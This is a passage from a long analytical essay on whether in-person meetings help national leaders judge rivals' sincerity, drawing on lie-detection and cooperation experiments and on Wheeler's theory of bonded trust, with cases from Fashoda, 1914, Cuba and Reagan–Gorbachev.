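Wong's second answer is that faking emotion is risky. Côté and colleagues had people negotiate with a partner who showed no emotion, faked anger, or summoned up real anger. People distrusted the partner who faked anger and resisted making concessions, but they conceded more to the one who was really angry. Wong treats this as a reason for diplomats to be genuine. But the successful partners had made themselves angry on purpose, so the result also gives diplomats a reason to learn to summon real emotions, as method actors do.

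A show of emotion can be informative even when it is deliberate. Diplomats are supposed to stay calm, so an outburst stands out, particularly from someone who rarely has one. US Secretary of State James Baker had sat patiently through four long meetings with the Syrian president, Hafez Assad. At the next one, in May 1991, he learned that Assad meant to go back on two compromises. Baker slammed his portfolio shut as hard as he could and announced that he was leaving. He recalled that Assad then seemed a little defensive for the first time. Baker had saved his anger for when it would matter, so the outburst was more a signal than an index.

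Wong's historical cases give less reason than he suggests to think that impressions formed in meetings are accurate. In September 1898, when British and French troops were facing each other at Fashoda on the Upper Nile, the British ambassador in Paris, Edmund Monson, called on the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé. Delcassé, who had been calm in most of their earlier meetings, declared that France would go to war before it accepted such an insult. Monson reported to London that Delcassé meant every word. The case supports Wong's point that words alone could convince a diplomat from the stronger country, but France backed down a few weeks later without a war. Delcassé may have been sincere and later changed his mind, or he may have been acting. Either way, Monson's impression was a poor guide to French policy.

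The July crisis of 1914 fits Wong's argument better. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, flew into a rage when the German ambassador, Count Pourtalès, suggested that Russia stay neutral in the quarrel between Austria and Serbia. Pourtalès left the meeting badly shaken and wrote in his diary that war with Russia seemed unavoidable unless Austria backed down, a prediction that proved correct.

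On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States was ready to destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He also promised that it would secretly remove its own missiles from Turkey within months. Some of their earlier conversations had turned into shouting matches. This time Kennedy hardly bothered with his usual complaints and kept saying that time was short. Dobrynin cabled Moscow that Kennedy was very upset and that he had never seen him like this. Wong thinks this change helped convince the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the promise about Turkey was sincere.

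Kennedy's distress was good evidence that he feared a war and wanted a settlement, but weaker evidence that his government would keep a secret promise months later, once the danger had passed. Khrushchev was not in the room and knew about the distress only from Dobrynin's written account. Wong acknowledges that Dobrynin and Khrushchev may have wanted to make the Americans look like the more anxious side, and that Kennedy's memoir doesn't describe the exchange. Wong offers his cases as signs that the idea is plausible and worth testing, not as proof.

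Wong is also cautious about whether diplomats read people better than other people do. Handbooks for diplomats have praised this skill for three centuries, but he knows of no systematic test. The closest evidence he cites is a 1972 study by McClelland and Dailey, in which high-performing American diplomats recognized emotions better than their average colleagues did. The study compared diplomats only with one another, not with the public.

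### What leaders rely on

Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue that leaders rely on personal impressions, drawing mainly on how Chamberlain judged Germany in the late 1930s and how Reagan judged the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. They also use the 1961 Vienna summit between John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev to show that a personal impression can worsen a leader's view of a rival as well as improve it.

Chamberlain and Reagan both gave weight to their impressions of the man they had met. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler was a disaster, while Reagan's more favourable view of Gorbachev holds up well. The same habit can lead to either result, so the fact that leaders rely on personal impressions can't show that doing so works. Knowing that they do is still useful to anyone trying to predict policy, because a mistaken impression can move a government as far as a correct one. It is also useful to a deceiver, who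 can work on the impression he makes in person.

Yarhi-Milo attributes the habit to the vividness of personal encounters. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, in *Human Inference* (1980), described information as vivid when it is emotionally interesting, concrete, easy to picture and close at hand. A rival talking in person about his grandchildren meets all these criteria, unlike a list of missile deployments. The leader therefore remembers the conversation more easily and gives it more weight, even if the list is better evidence of what the rival can or will do. Intelligence analysts, who were not in the room, are less influenced by the conversation.

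The idea that vivid information persuades people more than dull information has weaker laboratory support than its popularity suggests. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (Taylor and Thompson, 1982) reviewed the experiments up to then and found little sign that this is generally true. But leaders have far more to read than they have time for, and they can skip a document more easily than a conversation they took part in. Archival evidence about how leaders weigh impressions is probably a better guide to their behavior than experiments on students reading short texts.

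Giving too much weight to a vivid meeting can do a lot of harm, even if the meeting is real evidence. Take the earlier example, in which a frank conversation raises a president's confidence in a rival from 50 per cent to about 64 per cent. Suppose an analyst has also reported troop movements that are nine times as likely if the rival is insincere as if the rival is sincere. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the president should be only about 16 per cent confident. A president who forgets the report would still be 64 per cent confident, and so would make a concession that needs 60 per cent confidence.

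## How well do people judge honesty and trustworthiness in person?

People are only slightly better than chance at telling whether someone is lying. Psychologists test this by having some people lie and others tell the truth, then asking strangers to judge which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people made these judgments without training or lie detectors. On average, they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

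### Spotting lies

In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 statements by speakers they didn't know, and each statement lasted less than a minute. Across the experiments, judges correctly accepted 61 per cent of true statements but caught only 47 per cent of lies. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges scored above 60 per cent, and the best group scored 73 per cent. Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high scores to chance, because results vary more in small studies.

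Because people tend to believe what they are told, they judge honesty more accurately when fewer of the statements they hear are lies. Bond and DePaulo estimate that judges would be right about 60 per cent of the time if almost nobody lied, and about 48 per cent of the time if almost everybody did. Experimenters nearly always make half of the statements lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind. Nobody knows what share of the assurances given at summits are false, so it is unclear which estimate is closer to leaders' accuracy.

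People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) compares these explanations. According to Levine (2018), people all over the world hold the doubtful belief that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. But better beliefs would not help much, because psychologists have examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most are unrelated to it and the rest only weakly related. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who saw only a speaker's face, without sound, could not tell lies from truths at all. This is discouraging for leaders who hope to judge a rival's sincerity from facial expressions.

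Professional experience doesn't seem to help either. In 19 studies, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals were no more accurate than people without their experience who judged the same statements. People also tend to overestimate how well they can detect lies, as *Lying about money and game points by men and women* notes, and those who are confident in their judgments are not noticeably more accurate than those who are hesitant. A president's confidence in his judgment of a rival is therefore poor evidence that the judgment is correct.

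People may also judge others too much by themselves. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* describes a game in which players caught only 36 per cent of their opponent's lies. They relied too much on whether they had been lying themselves, as people would if they used their own minds as a model of others'. They also paid too little attention to how surprising the results were. An analyst can avoid this second mistake without meeting a rival leader, by checking how likely the leader's claims are.

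### What one good impression is worth

Suppose a president is 50 per cent confident that a rival is sincere, and can read honest people and liars with 54 per cent accuracy. If the rival seems honest, the president should multiply the odds of sincerity by 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. This raises the president's confidence from 0.50 to 0.54. After n favourable readings in a row, the odds are

(0.54 / 0.46)ⁿ

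Passing a trust threshold of 0.6 takes three favourable readings, and passing one of 0.9 takes fourteen. An unfavourable reading cancels out a favourable one. A costly signal that triples the odds has about the same effect as seven favourable readings, or slightly less.

This calculation assumes that the fourteen readings are independent, but they are not, because they all come from conversations with the same person. A rival who acts well enough to seem honest at the first meeting will probably seem honest at the next thirteen. In the extreme case, the later meetings add no information and the president should still be only 54 per cent confident, though he will probably feel much more confident.

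Using the separate figures for truths and lies gives almost the same result. Judges believed 61 per cent of honest speakers and about 52 per cent of liars, so seeming honest again raises confidence to about 0.54, and seeming dishonest lowers it to about 0.45. A bad impression is slightly more informative than a good one because people are reluctant to conclude that someone is lying. The earlier example, in which a frank conversation raised confidence to 0.64, assumed that meeting in person is more informative than these figures suggest.

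### Predicting whether a stranger will cooperate

After a real conversation with a stranger, people are somewhat better at predicting what that person will do. Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

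Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan used this version in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). In their experiment, 99 students talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play the game once with each of the other two. Players chose in private and predicted what their partners would choose. Their predictions were better than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a good reason to seem cooperative. An insincere leader has the same incentive, so the experiment resembles a summit more closely than most lie-detection studies do.

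Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, reported three attempts to repeat the result. In the first, 60 students predicted cooperation no better than chance. In the second and third, with 84 and 158 participants, people showed some ability to predict it. The researchers then combined these with the original experiment and two other replications, which gave them about 700 participants and nearly 1,400 predictions. In the combined data, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected.

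That effect is real but modest. If players predicted cooperation from 60 per cent of defectors, for example, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they would predict it from about 77 per cent of cooperators. A prediction of cooperation would then raise confidence that someone will cooperate from 0.50 to about 0.56. The results also varied a lot between studies, and players expected more cooperation than they got.

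The topic of conversation seems to matter. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes without telling them that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Players cooperated in about two thirds of their choices, but they could not predict better than chance who would cooperate with them or with the third member of the group. An earlier experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues found that four gestures, such as crossing one's arms and leaning back, went with less generous play. Manson and colleagues counted the same gestures and found no connection with defection. Leaders may therefore learn less about a rival from a pleasant dinner than from an hour discussing the issue that divides their governments.

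### Better prediction or more willingness?

Talking makes people much more likely to cooperate. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from games in which individuals gain by being selfish but the group does better if everyone cooperates. On average, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 standard deviations and written messages by 0.46. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so it may be weaker between two leaders.

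This doesn't show that people learned to judge each other more accurately. They might cooperate more because they had made promises, or because conversation made everyone more optimistic, whether or not the optimism was justified. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to separate these effects in a prisoner's dilemma at the University of Amsterdam. Their analysis covered 276 people in four groups:

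| Contact before choosing | Players who cooperated | Pairs in which only one cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 35% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | 24% | 32% |
| Two minutes of talk, without promises | 43% | 42% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% | 18% |

Meeting in silence barely helped players tell who would cooperate. Conversation helped more, especially when players could talk about what they would do. After free talk, the average player was 37 percentage points more confident in partners who cooperated than in partners who defected. The gap was 16 points when the rules banned promises and under 2 points after a silent meeting.

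He and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the total rise in cooperation to players recognizing what kind of person they were dealing with, and the rest to promises making people feel committed. The first share probably overstates how much accurate judgment contributed. They calculated it from how much players' beliefs changed, and a player who wrongly becomes optimistic will also cooperate more.

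The promises were surprisingly informative. Of the 57 players who cooperated after free talk, 54 had promised to do so, compared with 7 of the 17 who defected. If promises were equally informative elsewhere, hearing one would raise a listener's confidence that the speaker will cooperate from 0.50 to about 0.70. Ten defectors made no such promise, although the argument against cheap talk implies that all of them should have, presumably because many people dislike lying to someone they have just met, even for money. A leader who thinks it is a patriotic duty to deceive an enemy may not feel the same reluctance.

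More players cooperated when they could talk but not make promises than when they had not met, but one player also exploited the other in more of the pairs (42 per cent, compared with 35 per cent). With fewer than 40 pairs in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Still, it shows how a meeting could make leaders more willing to take risks without making them much better at judging whom to trust.

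Even accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that trusting people do better than selfish ones. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) argues that players in cooperation experiments can predict each other's behavior partly because many people cooperate only if they expect their partner to. Players in these experiments predicted better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than the conditional cooperators.

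A face-to-face conversation that makes two leaders more willing to cooperate is valuable when both are trustworthy but holding back out of fear, even if neither has become a better judge of character. If one of them intends to cheat, the same conversation makes the other easier to exploit.

### When an interview makes judgment worse

A meeting can also make people worse at using evidence they already have. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanael Peterson asked students to predict the grades of two fellow students from background information that included past grades. The participants also interviewed one of the two, asking whatever they liked, and they predicted that student's grades less accurately.

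In some of the interviews, the interviewee secretly chose answers at random. The interviewers formed impressions just as confidently as after real interviews, because they could make sense of almost any answer. In another experiment, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

The interviewers would have done better to rely on past grades, which predict future grades well, than to give weight to a weaker clue, the interviews. A leader may not have evidence as good as grades, but one who does could make the same mistake, like the president in the earlier example who forgot the report of troop movements.

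### In the room or on a screen

Experiments give little support for the idea that people detect lies better in the same room than when watching a recording. In the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed, judges were right about 50.5 per cent of the time with silent video, 53 per cent with sound alone and 54 per cent with both. People who read transcripts did about as well as those who could see and hear the speaker. A more recent experiment, *I Told You So!*, also found no significant difference in accuracy between audio, transcripts and video with sound.

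Eleven studies compared people who talked with a speaker to people who only observed. The two groups were about equally good at telling lies from truths, but the people in the conversation were more inclined to believe the speaker. Meeting in person may therefore make a speaker more persuasive without making the listener more accurate.

Manson and colleagues also showed recordings of their students' conversations to other people. The only viewers who came close to beating chance were those who didn't know while watching that they would have to make predictions, and even they were significantly accurate only about people of the opposite sex. This is weak evidence that observers judge better than participants, but they plausibly might, because someone trying to make a good impression has less attention to spare for the other person. An adviser sitting quietly at the table might notice things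 that the president misses.

In-person contact has a clearer advantage over writing for encouraging cooperation, but its advantage over video is less clear. In a four-player experiment by Jeannette Brosig and others, cited by He and colleagues, communication increased cooperation only if the players could see each other while they talked. A video call would meet that condition. Two leaders who already know what they want to agree on may get much of the benefit without travelling, though they would have fewer chances to speak privately between sessions.

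### How far do leaders resemble students?

Leaders have far more information than the people in these experiments. Bond and DePaulo point out that researchers usually hide the speaker's motives from the judges and demand an immediate answer. When people describe how they discovered a lie in real life, they seldom mention the liar's behavior at the time. They mostly describe physical evidence or information from someone else that came to light days, weeks or months later. A leader with good intelligence should therefore judge a rival better than a student judges a stranger, but much of that advantage would exist without a meeting.

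A meeting can make the intelligence more useful. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Maria Hartwig and colleagues taught police trainees to question suspects before revealing what they knew. These trainees detected lies far better than untrained ones, because liars often contradicted evidence they didn't know the police had. A president with satellite photographs of a secret site could ask about the site before showing them. This seems a more promising way to catch a lie than watching a rival's face, though it could reveal intelligence sources and is hard to combine with building a friendly relationship.

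Leaders are also practised performers who prepare what they will say. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges found planned statements harder to assess than unplanned ones. Judges who had previously seen or heard a speaker were right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had not. Repeated meetings therefore have some value, but people are also more willing to believe someone familiar.

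The high stakes of a summit may not make lies easier to spot. When experimenters gave speakers a stronger reason to be believed, judges became slightly better at distinguishing truths from lies, but comparisons across all the studies showed no such advantage. Motivated speakers also looked less honest even when they were telling the truth, so an honest leader who desperately needs an agreement could easily seem dishonest.

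Television game shows offer some evidence from ordinary people playing for larger sums. Contestants talk freely and then decide whether to cooperate or take everything. In two studies of such shows, promises predicted behaviour, but the contestants' choices were not correlated with each other. If contestants could tell who would cooperate, and cooperated only with those people, their choices should have matched more often.

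Interpreters probably make lies even harder to detect. People judge lies better when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see him, so the words and voice seem to matter more than the face. A leader who relies on an interpreter hears the rival's words in someone else's phrasing and voice. An unprepared liar would also be most likely to make a mistake when answering a difficult question, and the delay for interpretation gives him time to think first.

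## How do rival leaders come to trust each other?

Conversation makes students more cooperative but not much better at judging each other. Nicholas Wheeler thinks it can do more for national leaders. In his theory, two leaders who meet in the right frame of mind can form a relationship that changes what each wants, and they then understand each other's actions correctly. He once suggested that a dramatic gesture, a "leap in the dark", could start this process. Wheeler now emphasizes talking in person, as van de Wetering (2018) notes in a review of his book *Trusting Enemies*.

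### From fear to trust

The process begins with security dilemma sensibility, a leader's ability to see that a rival may be acting out of fear and that the leader's own actions may be causing that fear. Wheeler and Ken Booth developed the idea in a 2008 book. A president with this ability might wonder whether his own military exercises had prompted a rival's new missiles.

Many leaders never ask how they could come to trust a rival. The political scientist Ole Holsti described a "bad faith model" in which people attribute an enemy's hostile acts to character and its friendly acts to circumstances, so nothing the enemy does can improve their opinion of it. Leaders also tend to think their own country is obviously peaceful, which makes it hard for them to imagine anyone fearing it.

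Until the leaders meet, security dilemma sensibility is only a hunch. When they meet, each picks up what Wheeler calls an index of trustworthiness from the other's words, expressions and manner. According to Van de Wetering, Wheeler thinks people make this assessment within a fraction of a second and then process it consciously.

If the bonding goes well, two changes follow. The first is positive identification of interests, in which each leader comes to treat the other's security as part of his own. This goes further than having compatible interests. Two leaders who would both save money by reducing their border garrisons have compatible interests, but either would stop wanting the reductions if the savings disappeared. A leader who positively identifies with the other's interests would still want to relieve the rival's fear of invasion. The second change is humanization, in which each leader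 sees the other as a person and not just the representative of a hostile state.

If these changes go far enough, both leaders stop calculating the risk of betrayal. They know that betrayal is possible, but the possibility no longer affects their decisions. Wheeler calls this "trust as suspension". *The Leap of Faith*, a chapter on trust in general that predates his book, treats suspension as the element missing from accounts that explain trust only by reasons, habits or repeated communication.

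### Calculative and bonded trust

Leaders with bonded trust no longer weigh the risks of relying on each other, as leaders with calculative trust still do. In 2008, Wheeler objected to Kydd's definition of trust as a belief about the other side's preferences, because he thought relying on someone out of self-interest was contrary to the idea of trusting them.

This is partly a dispute about what "trust" means. A leader who is 95 per cent confident in a rival and one who has stopped calculating the risk will often make the same concession, but only the first will reconsider when bad news arrives.

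Wheeler also allows for cases in between, in which a leader has begun to bond with a rival but continues to calculate. His example, in his response in Jervis and colleagues, is President George H. W. Bush, who got on well with Gorbachev at Malta in 1989 but within months doubted his promise not to use violence in the Baltic republics. *Renewing the Study of Trust in World Politics* goes further, treating feeling and calculation as two dimensions of any trusting relationship, present in varying degrees.

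In Wheeler's theory, leaders who reach full suspension stop calculating whether to trust each other's intent and integrity, but they may still doubt each other's capacity to deliver. For example, a prime minister could be sure that a rival is honest but unsure whether the rival's army will obey.

In signalling theory, the costly act comes first and trust follows. Wheeler thinks bonded trust has to come first, because leaders tend to explain away an enemy's costly acts and can read them accurately only once they have that trust. If he is right, governments should first arrange for the leaders to meet in person, rather than open with a concession the rival can check, the approach signalling theory implies.

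### Why chemistry appears in some meetings

Wheeler's book does not explain why leaders bond at one meeting and not at another. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, bonded only at their third meeting, a private lunch in 1998. Their personalities alone can't explain the difference, because the same two men were at all three meetings.

Holmes and Wheeler looked for an answer in the work of the American sociologist Randall Collins, who studies everyday encounters as rituals. By a ritual he means any interaction with a familiar form, from a religious service to a chat between neighbours. A successful one leaves people confident, energetic and attached to each other, and a failed one leaves them drained. Collins lists four ingredients of success, which Holmes and Wheeler adapted for rival leaders:

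| Ingredient | In everyday encounters | Between rival leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Physical co-presence | People are close enough to react to each other's bodies | The leaders are in the same place |
| Barriers to outsiders | Everyone knows who is taking part | The leaders talk alone, or shut out the aides and interpreters around them |
| Shared focus | People attend to the same thing and know it | Both see that fear on each side drives the conflict, and each knows the other sees it |
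| Shared mood | People feel the same emotion | Each identifies with the other's interests and sees the other as a person |

The shared focus is the most interesting of the four. Suppose two presidents each privately believe that fear is driving their arms race. Neither knows that the other believes it, so each expects the other to exploit any conciliatory step. A conversation could show them that they share this belief. But each would need a reason to trust what the other said, since a leader who planned to cheat would also claim to understand his rival's fears.

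Holmes and Wheeler expect a meeting that lacks any of the four ingredients to have little effect or to leave the leaders worse off. The worst outcome is domination, in which one leader controls the encounter and the other submits. Kennedy felt he had submitted to Khrushchev at Vienna in 1961. *The Micro-sociology of International Meetings* (Bramsen, 2023) similarly distinguishes rapprochement, conflict, domination and low-intensity interaction.

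Holmes and Wheeler knew of no study that had applied Collins's model directly to diplomacy, so they turned to a study of speed dating by Daniel McFarland and colleagues, who analysed 1,100 four-minute dates between men and women. Couples felt a connection when both kept the conversation on the woman, who talked about herself while the man expressed sympathy and appreciation. Men conveyed excitement by laughing and varying their volume, and women by raising and varying their pitch. Traits such as height explained much of whether couples connected, but their behaviour mattered too.

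Speed daters are looking for someone they like, and unlike leaders, they don't have to defend a country's interests. The behaviour might also result from the connection, since people who already like each other probably laugh more. Holmes and Wheeler see the same difficulty in diplomacy. When Kim Jong-un and the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, spent 30 minutes alone on a bench in 2018, the privacy might have helped them bond, or they might have wanted it because they had already bonded.

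The diplomatic version of the model is also nearly circular. Researchers can measure laughter and pitch, but Holmes and Wheeler define a shared mood as positive identification plus humanization, the same two things that make up bonding in Wheeler's book. The model therefore predicts a bond between leaders who already care about each other's security. Holmes and Wheeler mention wearable sensors that record speech patterns and tone of voice, which would allow a fairer test if any leaders agreed to wear them.

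Personality still matters in Holmes and Wheeler's model. They expect narcissistic leaders to find bonding harder, because people with narcissistic personality disorder can often work out what someone else is thinking but struggle to feel what that person feels. They expect bonding to be easier for high self-monitors, who pay close attention to the impression they make and adjust their behaviour to it. Wheeler also expects leaders who trust people outside their own group to be more open to a rival's fears, and leaders who rely on intuition to be readier to act on that openness.

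Leaders may be unlikely to develop chemistry in some conflicts. Holmes and Wheeler repeat a remark attributed to the Emperor Charles V that he and Francis I of France were in perfect accord because they both wanted Milan. Leaders can discover through conversation that they have misread each other, or that they had understood each other correctly. Holmes and Wheeler leave open whether two leaders with completely opposed goals could bond at all.

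### Bonds formed at a distance

Wheeler and Holmes (2021) relaxed their earlier requirement that leaders meet. In *The strength of weak bonds*, they argued that letters can create weak bonds, which reduce distrust and help to calm a crisis, but that strong bonds still require meeting in person. They studied the letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis and the exchanges between Reagan and Gorbachev.

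In *Interpersonal Diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2026) developed the theory at book length and applied it to nuclear crises. One case follows Kennedy and Khrushchev from distrust in 1961 to trust in 1963. Others concern India and Pakistan in the 1980s, including the relationship between Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq. They also ask whether letters and virtual technology can replace some of what happens in face-to-face meetings.

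Kennedy and Khrushchev's meeting in Vienna went badly, and they never met again. Any trust they had by 1963 therefore grew through letters and intermediaries. This makes the theory relevant to more leaders, but it weakens the case that trust depends on meeting in person.

Holmes and Wheeler's 2019 article gives one practical reason why video calls may build less trust than meeting in person. Leaders on a call can't see who is off camera on the other side, so neither can be sure that the conversation is private. The article also cites research in which people found video conferencing cold and impersonal. Leaders may still be able to form a weak bond over video despite these problems.

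A crisis may help to build trust. *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts* (Wille, Simon and colleagues, 2026), a forum to which Wheeler and Holmes contributed, proposes that rivals can bond through the shared experience of handling a conflict successfully. *Trust in Conflict* (Deitelhoff, Forst and colleagues, 2022) had already challenged the assumption that trust and conflict are opposites. Signalling theory can also explain much of this, because a rival who resisted the temptation to attack during a crisis has given better evidence of restraint than any conversation could.

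### Are the conditions too demanding?

Janice Gross Stein calls Wheeler's conditions for trust "extraordinarily demanding". Leaders need security dilemma sensibility, a meeting, humanization, bonding, and a new understanding of their identities and interests, and the process may collapse if any one is missing. If the five were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of occurring, all five would occur only about 8 per cent of the time. The conditions probably reinforce one another, which would improve the odds, but Wheeler's own cases suggest that success is rare. Only Reagan and Gorbachev achieved both bonded trust and an agreement. Pakistan's army wrecked the peace process between Vajpayee and Sharif, and President Obama never met Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

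Stein concludes that the theory may be "elegant but largely irrelevant". Rarity alone doesn't justify that conclusion, since a process that happened once and helped to end the Cold War would be worth understanding. Her stronger point is that rivals can make peace without this process. Sadat and Begin disliked each other, yet Egypt and Israel reached a treaty after two years of hard bargaining with American help, and the treaty has lasted since 1979.

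Wheeler replies that the theory is broader than Stein suggests, because leaders can bond to some degree while still calculating, as Bush did. This lets the theory cover more cases but makes it less distinctive, because leaders who still calculate can treat a bond as one more piece of evidence, which a rationalist model can easily include.

It is also hard to say which leaders have reached suspension. In his reply, Wheeler first accepts that only the American and Soviet leaders had a relationship of bonded trust, but later says Vajpayee and Sharif formed one too. Other scholars will struggle to test the theory if Wheeler himself classifies the same pair inconsistently.

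In another review of the book, Hosking (2019) supports much of Wheeler's argument but questions how far identity change and suspension explain the historical cases, pointing to the background work of other officials. In *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, Ku and Mitzen (2022) argue that research on trust between leaders overlooks a more general confidence in the international system. Overlooking either the officials' work or this general confidence could make two leaders' personal bond look more important than it was.

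### Which comes first, the bond or the judgment?

Keren Yarhi-Milo mainly objects that Wheeler's theory explains past meetings well but predicts little about future ones. It does not specify when face-to-face contact will produce bonded trust, or whether security dilemma sensibility is a fixed trait or something leaders acquire with experience. Wheeler concedes that the theory is weak at prediction, and he tries to fix this in his work with Holmes on social bonding.

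She also finds that Wheeler's argument appears circular. He says leaders must acquire an index of each other's trustworthiness before they can bond, yet he claims that bonded trust comes before the accurate reading of signals. If recognizing an index is a way of reading signals accurately, it seems to be both a cause and a result of the bond.

Wheeler distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Indices are cues that leaders pick up from each other in person, before they form a bond. Signals are acts of state, such as Sadat's journey to Jerusalem, which leaders can read accurately only after the bond has formed.

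This removes the contradiction but makes everything depend on the first judgment. Van de Wetering says Wheeler avoids the problem of misreading because he takes psychological research to show that people are excellent judges of trustworthiness face to face. The experiments on lie detection and cooperation don't support that. If a leader misjudges the rival's cues, the bond will make him more likely to misread what the rival's state does next, because he will explain away warnings just as distrustful leaders explain away reassurance.

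For this reason, Van de Wetering thinks Wheeler should have examined Chamberlain's misjudgment of Hitler in more depth. Wheeler could reply that Hitler never reciprocated, so the two men had no bonded trust. But if bonded trust exists only when both leaders have judged correctly, the claim that it leads to correct judgments is partly true by definition. The claim is also of little use to a leader during a summit, who can feel his own trust but can't check whether it meets the definition.

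### Fake bonding

Wheeler and Holmes wrote the post *Fake bonding?* (2018) for that year's Helsinki summit between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. They worried that Kim Jong-un might have feigned a bond with Trump in Singapore a month earlier, and that Putin might do the same.

In his response to Stein and Yarhi-Milo, Wheeler describes several cases in which one or both leaders are faking. If both are faking and both know it, neither gains an advantage. If only one is faking, he can lull the other into a false sense of security and then exploit it. Wheeler adds a more hopeful possibility, which he credits to Holmes, that two leaders who are pretending may come to mean it over time.

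According to Wheeler, outsiders can look for two signs of a genuine bond, which are what the leaders say about each other and whether they have stopped calculating risk. Statements are weak evidence, since a leader who was faking would praise the relationship just as warmly. The second sign would be more convincing, but outsiders cannot directly observe what leaders are thinking. Historians may find traces of it decades later in private letters and records, though Wheeler acknowledges that no such material was available for Trump and Kim.

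A government's behaviour doesn't settle whether leaders have bonded either. Wheeler argues that they may have bonded even while their armed forces keep preparing for war with each other. This is reasonable, because officials would draw up war plans anyway, but it means that continued military planning can't be used as evidence against a bond.

Before Helsinki, Wheeler and Holmes proposed a more practical starting point. If Trump and Putin extended New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, Trump would have some claim to have forged a bond. An extension would have been useful evidence that both governments wanted to limit the danger, but leaders who disliked each other could have agreed to one for the same reason. Trump left office without extending the treaty. Joe Biden, who claimed no personal bond with Putin, agreed an extension with him within weeks of taking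 office.

Leaders are better placed than outsiders to judge whether the warmth between them is real, but perhaps not by much. A leader knows whether his own warmth is real but has to guess about the other's. His confidence in that guess may be misplaced, since interviewers in the interview experiments were just as confident in their impressions of people who were answering at random. High self-monitors are especially hard to judge, because the skills that should help them bond, noticing how they come across and adjusting to the other person, would also help them fake it.

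### Should a leader stop calculating?

Sincere trust can still be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, and holds that trust is well-grounded only if the people in the relationship are trustworthy. The fact that a leader has honestly stopped worrying about betrayal therefore doesn't show what his rival plans to do.

Suspension also changes a decision only when calculation would have led to a different one. The large concession in the earlier example gains 4 units if the rival reciprocates and loses 36 if he doesn't, so a leader needs to be 90 per cent confident to make it. Suppose a series of good meetings has made a leader 95 per cent confident. Both a calculating leader and a bonded one would go ahead. Then a satellite photograph arrives that is four times as likely if the rival is cheating as if he is honest. The calculating leader's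 confidence falls to about 83 per cent, and he stops. The bonded leader carries on and loses about 3 units on average.

The best argument for suspension is that constant suspicion is itself harmful. A leader who takes precautions after every ambiguous report may frighten the rival and restart the spiral that the meetings had ended. People may also behave better when others trust them. If complete trust raised a rival's reliability from 85 to 95 per cent, the increase would make trust worth the risk.

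But a leader can get most of these benefits without suspending judgment, because the rival can see only whether the leader acts generously, not whether he has stopped calculating. A leader could decide in advance to overlook minor incidents and ask about puzzling ones before responding, while keeping in mind what evidence would make him change course. He would still be calculating, but he would be taking into account the damage that suspicion can do.

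Even on Wheeler's account, leaders have to keep calculating whether a rival can deliver on a promise. If a leader is certain of a rival's good faith but thinks there is only an 85 per cent chance that the rival's government will carry out the promise, the large concession is still a bad bet. Wheeler points out that armed forces can go on planning for the worst, which suggests a sensible division of labour: the leader builds the relationship while officials keep assessing the risk. This protects the country only if the leader listens to the officials' warnings, and a leader who has stopped calculating may see no reason to listen.

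## What did the meetings with Gorbachev change at the end of the Cold War?

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev are the only pair of rivals in Wheeler's book who formed a full bond and also reached an agreement, so if meetings can help end a rivalry, the effect should be easiest to find in their case. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In May 1988, during the two men's fourth summit in two and a half years, a reporter in Red Square asked Reagan whether he still thought so. With Gorbachev beside him, Reagan said he had been talking about "another time, another era".

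The meetings with Gorbachev are also an unusually good case to check, because note-takers on both sides recorded the talks. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev gave his diary and his notes of Politburo discussions to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Historians can therefore compare what each side thought before and after a meeting without relying only on memoirs.

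### Three explanations

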